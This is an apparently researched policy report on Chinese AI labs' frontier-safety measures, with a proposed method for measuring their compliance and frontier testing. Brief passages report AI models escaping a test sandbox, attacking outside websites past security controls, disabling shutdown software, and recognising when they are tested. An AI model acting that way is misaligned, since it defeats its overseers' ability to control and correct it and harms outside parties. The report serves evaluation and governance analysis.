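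The supervising ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. Having a committee decide is better than leaving the decision to the team that built the model, but everyone with a vote seems to work for a company that wants to release it. Yicai doubts whether voluntary commitments like these will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

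The policy applies to models that DeepSeek releases as weights or offers through its website and API. Neither the published accounts nor the filing describes an approval step for models that the company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents were in internal use when they attacked Hugging Face. DeepSeek does promise to protect its infrastructure against outsiders who try to steal its models' parameters.

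Outsiders will be able to check one important part of DeepSeek's policy, the promise to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. According to 程, the card and any technical report will state which risk areas DeepSeek assessed, summarise the results, including those of outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release decision. DeepSeek published nothing like this for V3.2. If its next major model comes without the promised summary, outsiders will know that the company has broken its own policy.

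### What came before the export draft

The Business Times says the cuts in cyber ability followed a government proposal to ban exports of such technology, which suggests that the proposal caused them. The Commerce Ministry's draft dates from 16 October. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3 two months earlier, and Báo Mới dates the company's open-weight framework with Concordia to September.

Moonshot also began a review in September, after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Mint reports the review but not its outcome. The draft cannot have prompted the review, though a general fear of regulators might have. The review doesn't obviously explain Moonshot's next step either, because the researchers had exposed a problem with weapons and the reported change to Kimi K3.1 Pro concerned hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in the same month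 as the draft, but neither Business Times article gives the day.

The measures at Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek all became public after the draft, but the companies may have decided on them earlier. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max a month after the draft, and Tencent had even less time. Qwen4-Max has about the same total parameters as Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion) but uses a quarter fewer per token, which suggests that Alibaba trained it from scratch. Training a model of that size normally takes longer than a month, so if Alibaba filtered the data for the main training run, it probably decided to do so before 16 October. But it could have filtered the data for later fine-tuning within a few weeks, and Singh does not say which data it filtered.

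Officials may also have told companies what was coming. *MiniMax Just Locked Out the West*, an August newsletter from AI Under Heaven, relays a Financial Times report that the Commerce Ministry was talking with Chinese labs about limiting foreign access to model weights. In a speech on 17 July, Xi Jinping had both encouraged open source and warned about the advance of AI, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). So state pressure could have influenced every measure in the table, even those that preceded the draft. In early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

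The draft measures' ban on malicious-code tools would give a company good reason to reduce a model's offensive cyber ability, but it would not explain Alibaba's CBRN training or DeepSeek's tests of resistance to shutdown. The draft also promises automatic licences for open-source releases, so it gave Alibaba little reason to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights, though the talks that the Financial Times described might have given it one. Alibaba also sells access to the model, which is easier when nobody else can host it. It has promised to release smaller versions as open weights.

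### Incidents, attackers and competitors

The summer's incidents came before all the measures except possibly Z.ai's. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got past security controls and attacked outside websites. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute but did not try to attack other companies. In October the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

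These incidents closely match the measures on hacking, and they give companies a reason to act that has nothing to do with Chinese regulators. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach the point where they could do real harm. Companies have good reason to present their motives this way, but his remark also offers a simple explanation for why so many of them acted within a few months of each other, which is that their models had become so good at hacking that the danger was hard to ignore.

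After the CrowdStrike report, Fangcun published results on 27 October showing that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 sometimes disabled its shutdown software. The Straits Times described Fangcun's report as an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. Concordia's assessment appeared a month later, and the policy a week after that. Testing a model in five areas takes time, so DeepSeek may well have commissioned Concordia before Fangcun published its results, rather than in response to them.

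DeepSeek may also have been responding to American competitors. OpenAI described its risk controls on 18 November and said it had paused some internal training. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, and the company postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, according to Yicai. DeepSeek is unlikely to have written a 12-page policy and set up a committee in three days, so the American announcements better explain why it published the policy that week than why it wrote one.

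DeepSeek's December 2024 commitments, which Singer described, are a weak explanation for its first published policy on these risks, because the policy came almost two years later. The commitments may have made the policy easier to adopt, but something in 2026 must have given DeepSeek a reason to publish it.

### Foreign law and foreign customers

The phrase "systemic risk" is unusual in Chinese debates about AI safety but common in European ones. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The largest Chinese model released by mid-October used about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly twice that threshold. If its developer offers it in the EU, the Act's duties for models with systemic risk probably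 apply, and open weights do not exempt such models. Smaller models from the same developer may fall below the threshold.

California's SB 53 is a less likely influence. It covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. No Chinese model was thought to have crossed the computing threshold by October, so the law probably did not apply to any of the five companies that autumn.

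The European Commission (2025) recommends a code of practice that providers can use to comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter asks them to write a framework for managing systemic risks and names four that they must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's four risk areas are nearly the same. The timing also fits, since the Commission was due to gain the power to fine providers of general-purpose models under the Act in August 2026.

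However, DeepSeek could have found the same list in a Chinese source. The framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia sets red lines in the same areas and also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek hired Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, in the same period, so European terms may have reached DeepSeek that way. None of the Chinese reports on the policy mentions the AI Act or SB 53, which makes it less likely that the policy itself cites either law.

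DeepSeek's ethics committee also seems to be modelled on a Chinese rule. China's 2023 measures on science and technology ethics review require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up a committee of at least seven people, with a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size and the same posts. DeepSeek seems to have given this committee the job of supervising frontier risks, although the 2023 measures do not contain DeepSeek's levels or its conditions for releasing weights.

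Foreign legal risk can also lead a Chinese company to give up users abroad. When MiniMax released the weights of its video model H3 in August, its licence barred people in the United States, the EU, the UK and South Korea from using them without permission. The company cited uncertain rules on deepfakes, content safety and copyright, according to AI Under Heaven. Hollywood studios were also suing it. DeepSeek has not been reported to have done anything similar, and a published risk policy would help it stay in those markets.

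Customers abroad have reasons to want such documents whatever the law requires. A European bank that runs V4 Pro on its own servers gets none of DeepSeek's external filters and has to supply its own. It cannot read the dossier that DeepSeek gave the CAC, and much of that dossier would concern Chinese political content anyway. Concordia's report covers more of what the bank needs to know, including whether an attacker could use the model for hacking. Commercial motives like this would explain why DeepSeek paid an outside assessor and let it publish the results, though neither the filing nor the export draft required it to.

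## How published evaluations could measure the gap

Measuring the gap between compliance work and frontier work requires classifying both kinds of test by the same rules, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. SemiAnalysis counted Chinese releases with a published safety result but did not separate toxicity scores from bioweapons tests. The Future of Life Institute recorded which dangerous-capability tests companies had published but did not compare them with tests on China's 31 regulated content categories. The method below is therefore a new proposal, and the figures for firms A to D are invented.

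### What existing schemes offer

The most detailed scheme for scoring developers' documents comes from SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. They published their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can check any score they disagree with.

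However, a framework sets out what a company promises to do, and the dispute about Chinese companies is largely about which tests they have run. The scheme also can't score companies without a framework, which at the time included Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Stelling and colleagues left out model cards partly because the cards vary too much in detail, even within one company, to score consistently. Any measure of testing has to use the cards, but scoring them on simpler questions, such as whether they report a test for a given harm, can reduce the inconsistency.

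The Future of Life Institute reads model cards, and its evidence tables are the closest thing to the coding proposed here. Its grades are harder to use because a reader can't trace a company's D to a particular missing test. Seven reviewers graded the areas they knew, weighted each indicator as they thought right, and kept their individual grades confidential.

Coders also need to read the content of safety sections, not just their headings. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined 64,116 model cards that had a section on risks and found that about 85 percent contained no substantive risk information. Many of the rest repeated one another. A safety section copied from an earlier model's card should therefore count only if it reports a result for the new model.

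### Which models and documents to collect

The sample would contain each developer's flagship, meaning its most capable publicly available general-purpose model, from every half-year between January 2025 and December 2026. It would cover the nine Chinese companies in SemiAnalysis's count, five American ones (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and Mistral, for a total of at most 60 models. Using only flagships keeps a company from looking worse just because it released many sizes of the same model.

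For each model, two people would separately search the model card, technical report, launch announcement and later papers, in Chinese and English, and include anything published within six months of release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a database of reported benchmark results from 35 developers, would help them find tests, though they should check each result against the original document.

One person can easily miss results, as Jeffrey Ding did when he wrote in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that CAICT's benchmark was shrinking. The searchers should also count only published results, not announced plans.

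*Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to developers' published safety frameworks, and a company could also edit a model card without disclosing it. The searchers should therefore save a dated copy of every document they use.

They should also record who ran each test, who paid for it and who decided what to publish. CAISI lists its own evaluations of GLM-5.2 separately from Z.ai's self-reported results, and the same separation is needed here. The main measures would include tests that a developer ran or commissioned. Tests that outsiders ran on their own initiative would go in a separate column, because they show how a model behaves but aren't evidence of the developer's effort.

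### How to code a test

For each model, coders would record whether the developer published a test result for each of the 31 regulated categories and each of four frontier domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, and loss of control. They would note tests on radiological and nuclear weapons but not count them, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and DeepSeek's policy both leave out those weapons.

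Some tests fit both lists, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. Under the proposed rule, a test belongs to a frontier domain if a successful answer or action would give someone real help in causing severe harm, or if the test measures a model's tendency to escape human control. All other tests go on the regulated list, and no test counts twice.

| What the test measures | Where it counts |
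|---|---|
| Whether the model praises a terrorist attack | Regulated: promoting terrorism |
| Whether it explains how to make a nerve agent | Frontier: chemical and biological |
| Whether it writes a false news story | Regulated: false and harmful information |
| How far it changes people's beliefs in an experiment | Frontier: manipulation |
| Whether it discloses someone's private details | Regulated: privacy |
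| Whether it writes working malware | Frontier: cyber |
| Whether it disables its own shutdown software | Frontier: loss of control |

This rule favours the companies' defenders because it counts disputed tests as frontier tests, so the coders should repeat the calculation with the opposite rule. A single disputed test can change the gap by 0.28. If a company's only test on terrorism moves to a frontier domain that had no other test, the company's regulated coverage falls by 1/31, or 0.03, and its frontier coverage rises by 1/4, or 0.25.

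Large benchmarks raise a similar problem because one score may combine questions on fraud, hacking and poisons. A category should count only if the developer reports a separate result for it. If DeepSeek gave only an overall HarmBench score for R1, that score would not count toward R1's frontier coverage. A second, looser calculation could count every category a benchmark covers.

Four of the 31 categories in the Chinese list are catch-alls, such as "other commercial violations". Coders should count these only when a test covers a harm that no other category in the same group names. TC260 limits the last two categories, on inaccurate and unhelpful answers, to sensitive services such as medicine. Coders should apply the same limit so that a score on school mathematics doesn't count as compliance work.

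American companies also have little reason to test whether a model incites subversion of the Chinese state or harms China's national image. Low regulated coverage therefore means something different for them than for Chinese companies, so repeating the comparison without the openly political categories would be useful.

### Checking that the coders agree

Two coders should answer every question without seeing each other's answers, and publish how often their answers matched before they resolved any differences. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score each criterion and two others review the scores. This catches errors, but a reviewer who sees the first score may be inclined to accept it.

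A simple percentage overstates agreement when most answers are "no". Sixty models and 35 questions give 2,100 decisions. Suppose both coders say yes 150 times and no 1,850 times, and each says yes alone 50 times. They agree on 95 percent of decisions. But each coder says yes only 200 times, so they would agree on about 83 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

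(0.952 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.72

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.72 is good but well below what 95 percent would lead a reader to expect. The coders should report kappa separately for the regulated and frontier questions. Only 240 decisions concern frontier questions, and strong agreement on the other 1,860 could hide frequent disagreement on those.

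### The measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Publication rate | Flagships with at least one published evaluation, divided by all the company's flagships |
| Regulated coverage | Regulated categories tested, divided by 31 |
| Frontier coverage | Frontier domains tested, divided by 4 |
| Gap | Regulated coverage minus frontier coverage |
| Depth | The highest level of test published in each frontier domain, from 0 to 5 |
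| Delay | Days from the model's release to publication of the result; negative if the result came first |

Depth is necessary because a company could get full frontier coverage with four short quizzes. Level 0 means no test, and the other levels are:

1. The developer asks plain questions and counts harmful answers or refusals.
2. It asks the questions again with jailbreaks or other attacks.
3. It measures what the model can do as released.
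4. It measures what the model can do with its refusals removed and with the tools or extra computing time that a serious attacker might use.
5. It runs a controlled experiment on how much the model helps people cause harm, or how much it influences them.

These levels only rank tests, and a level 4 test isn't twice as good as a level 2 test, so it is better to report the level for each domain than an average. Few tests reach level 5. The Future of Life Institute recorded one that would for manipulation, a Google DeepMind study that compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's effect on people's beliefs with a non-AI baseline.

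### A worked example

Suppose four firms each release five flagships. The coverage figures below are averages for the models that have a published evaluation.

| Firm | Publication rate | Regulated coverage | Frontier coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 5 | 20/31 = 0.65 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.40 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 3/31 = 0.10 | 4/4 = 1.00 | −0.90 |
| C | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 of 5 | 31/31 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 0 |

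Firm A fits the critics' description, since its published tests cover most of the regulated list but only one frontier domain. Firm B shows the opposite pattern. Firms C and D both have a gap of zero, although C has published nothing and D has published a test for every item on both lists. Ranking the firms by the size of the gap would therefore put C level with D and ahead of A and B.

The gap is also misleading if it includes models with no published evaluation. Firm A published results for only one of its five flagships. If the other four count as zeros, its average gap falls from 0.40 to 0.08, so A could look more balanced by publishing less. The gap should therefore cover only models with a published evaluation, and the publication rate should appear beside it. Firm C's gap should be listed as "unknown".

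### The frontier half, applied to real models

The Future of Life Institute's evidence, collected up to 3 June 2026, is detailed enough for a rough trial of the frontier measure. The institute treats automated AI research and scheming separately, but both count as loss of control here.

| Flagship | Domains with a published test | Frontier coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | All four | 1.00 |
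| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | All four | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | All except manipulation | 0.75 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | All except manipulation | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Three or four | 0.75 or 1.00 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | None or one | 0 or 0.25 |
| V4 (DeepSeek) | None | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | None | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | None | 0 |

Two entries depend on how coders apply the rules. xAI published tests of honesty and of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). The institute treats them as covering both deception and manipulation, but a stricter coder might count them only towards loss of control. Z.ai's benchmark score for GLM-5 on finding software flaws would count at level 3 under the proposed rules because it measures a dangerous capability. A coder who required a stated risk assessment would leave it out.

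The table also shows that coverage alone doesn't measure how deep the tests went. Grok 4.1 scores at least as high as GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's cyber tests went much deeper than xAI's two public benchmarks.

These scores can change quickly. DeepSeek's V4 scores zero on the institute's evidence, but Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, published on 26 November, covers all four domains, so the assessed version would score 1.00. If "0813" in that version's name is its release date, the assessment was published 105 days after release. A three-month limit on publication would have excluded it, which is one reason to allow six months and record the delay. Nobody has coded these models against the 31 regulated categories, so their gaps remain unknown.

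### Matched requests

Coverage measures what companies publish about testing, which may differ from what they train their models to do. Comparing a model's responses to requests for regulated content with its responses to dangerous requests would check the training directly. CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek measured the two kinds of response in different ways.

The testers would write 200 pairs of requests of similar length, tone and directness, such as one for a separatist pamphlet and one for a pamphlet on making a toxin. They would give the model each request both plainly and with the same jailbreaks, in Chinese and English, and test downloaded weights without filters where possible. They would also need to distinguish a refusal from an evasive answer or a recital of the official position, because a model trained to give the official position is under political control even if it never refuses.

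Suppose a Chinese model refuses 95 percent of regulated requests and 93 percent of dangerous ones when asked plainly, but 80 percent and 20 percent under jailbreaks. The gap widens from 2 percentage points to 60, with a margin of error of about 8 points on the larger gap. This would suggest that the developer had worked much harder to make its political refusals withstand jailbreaks.

Another possible explanation is that most public jailbreaks were written to extract dangerous instructions, so they may work better on those requests. The testers should therefore include jailbreaks designed for political requests. They should also run the dangerous requests on American models and Mistral's, to see how much of the weakness is shared by models that never went through a Chinese filing.

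### Changes around a new rule

The timing of tests is a second way to check motive. Companies that test mainly for what rules require should start testing for a new risk around the time a rule covers it. China's planned mandatory standard for agents is a good chance to check this, because researchers can compare what companies publish about agents before and after it takes effect.

The measurement needs a comparison group, because a major incident could prompt companies everywhere to test more. Suppose the number of Chinese flagships with a published agent-safety test rises from one of nine to seven of nine, and the number of foreign flagships with one rises from three of six to four of six. The Chinese share rises by 67 percentage points and the foreign share by 17. The 50-point difference is an estimate of what the standard added, but a very rough one, because with only 15 companies, one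 company's decision could change it by 11 or 17 points.

Companies often know a rule is coming before it takes effect. Several of them helped draft the filing standard, and the Future of Life Institute notes that draft Chinese rules can lead companies to comply early. A researcher who starts counting only when the final text is published or takes effect could therefore mistake early compliance for voluntary work. For the agent standard, the period treated as "before" the rule should end by 28 July 2026, when the press reported the project.

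### What each view predicts

| Evidence | Compliance comes first | Frontier work happens out of view | Rules are widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rate | Low unless a rule requires publication | Low | Rises if new rules require disclosure |
| Gap in published tests | Positive | Any value, since the public tests are a poor sample | Positive at first, then shrinking |
| Depth of frontier tests | Mostly levels 1 and 2 | Levels 3 and above in private records | Rises to whatever level the rules specify |
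| Delay | Long, if results appear at all | Private records show testing before release | Shortens if rules set a deadline |
| Matched requests under jailbreaks | Dangerous refusals fail much more often than regulated ones | Both hold up about equally well | Dangerous refusals improve as rules cover them |
| Timing | Frontier tests start when a rule requires them | Tests began before any rule | Frontier tests spread after each new rule |

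The first and third views make nearly the same prediction about timing, because both assume that companies follow the rules. They disagree about whether binding rules will cover frontier risks, which can be checked by reading the rules. A jump in testing after the agent standard would support the claim that companies respond to regulation and give critics fewer grounds for complaint.

The first two views are harder to separate using public documents, because companies could publish few evaluations under either. The matched requests are more informative, because a company can hide its test records but not the behaviour of a model it has released. Their results could still mislead if a company tests for dangerous capabilities, finds none and decides that stronger refusals are unnecessary.

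### Estimating private tests

The biggest problem with this method is that companies may not publish all their safety tests, but the filing requirement offers a partial check. A Chinese company with a filed chatbot should have tested all 31 regulated categories, so the share of those results it publishes roughly measures how open it is about tests it almost certainly ran.

Suppose firm A is Chinese and has a filed chatbot. It published results for 20 of the 31 regulated categories, or 65 percent, and for one of the four frontier domains. If it had tested all four domains and had the same 65 percent chance of publishing each, it would have had about a 13 percent chance of publishing one or none. The single published domain is therefore moderate evidence that firm A tested fewer than four. By the same calculation, a company that published only three regulated categories would have a 95 percent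 chance of publishing one frontier domain or none, so doing so would be almost no evidence of how many it tested.

This calculation assumes that a company is equally willing to publish both kinds of result and makes a separate decision about each result. The first assumption could be wrong because a company might withhold a bioweapons result that is embarrassing or hazardous. The second could be wrong because a company might publish all its frontier results in one report.

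### Selective publication and recognised tests

Companies can also choose which results to publish, even when outsiders run the tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), some evaluators may publish freely once the model is out, others must let the company review their text first, and in some cases the company writes its own summary of the evaluator's findings. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Coders should record which arrangement applied to each test and check whether the results change when they include only tests that the evaluator could publish freely.

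Readers can also compare a developer's figures with independent results for the same model and benchmark. If the developer's figures are consistently better, the developer may be selecting favourable results or using an easier set-up. If DeepSeek's promised model cards list a risk area as assessed but give no result, readers will be able to see the omission.

Models that recognise when they are being tested could also distort the results of the matched requests, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that such recognition has become more common. Coverage isn't affected, because it counts tests and ignores their results. A question about nerve agents looks more like a test than one about separatism, which an ordinary user might ask. If a model refuses more when it suspects a test, it will seem better guarded against dangerous requests than it is,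 and the results will understate the difference that critics expect to find. Where a model's written reasoning is visible, testers should check it for signs that the model recognised the test, and report the results with and without those cases.

### What an outside audit could add

Only someone with access to a company's records can find out what it tested privately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information, including training processes, records of how companies allocate computing power, and staff interviews. It argues that public information rarely shows the exact test conditions or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

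Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second requires more access and less trust in the company's statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

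An auditor could fill in the same 35-question sheet from a company's internal records. If DeepSeek's frontier coverage for an earlier model were 0 in public but 1.00 in private, its defenders would have been right about its testing, leaving only its secrecy to criticize. If private coverage were also 0, the critics would have been right. The auditor would need at least the second level of assurance, because at the first a company could leave out tests with bad results.

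The same records would be better evidence of motive than any published document. They would show how many staff hours and how much computing power went to each kind of test, and whether frontier testing began before or after a regulator raised the subject. An auditor could report the proportions and dates without publishing dangerous test questions or commercial secrets.

It is less clear who could do this in China. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial and political influence. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has government support and Concordia AI has an agreement with DeepSeek, which makes both less suitable. A joint team could reduce the problem if its members had different backers and each could publish a dissent. A Chinese company may also hesitate to show foreign auditors the dossier it gave the CAC. They wouldn't need it, because the official standard already sets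 out what the compliance tests cover, but they would need the dated records of the company's other safety work.
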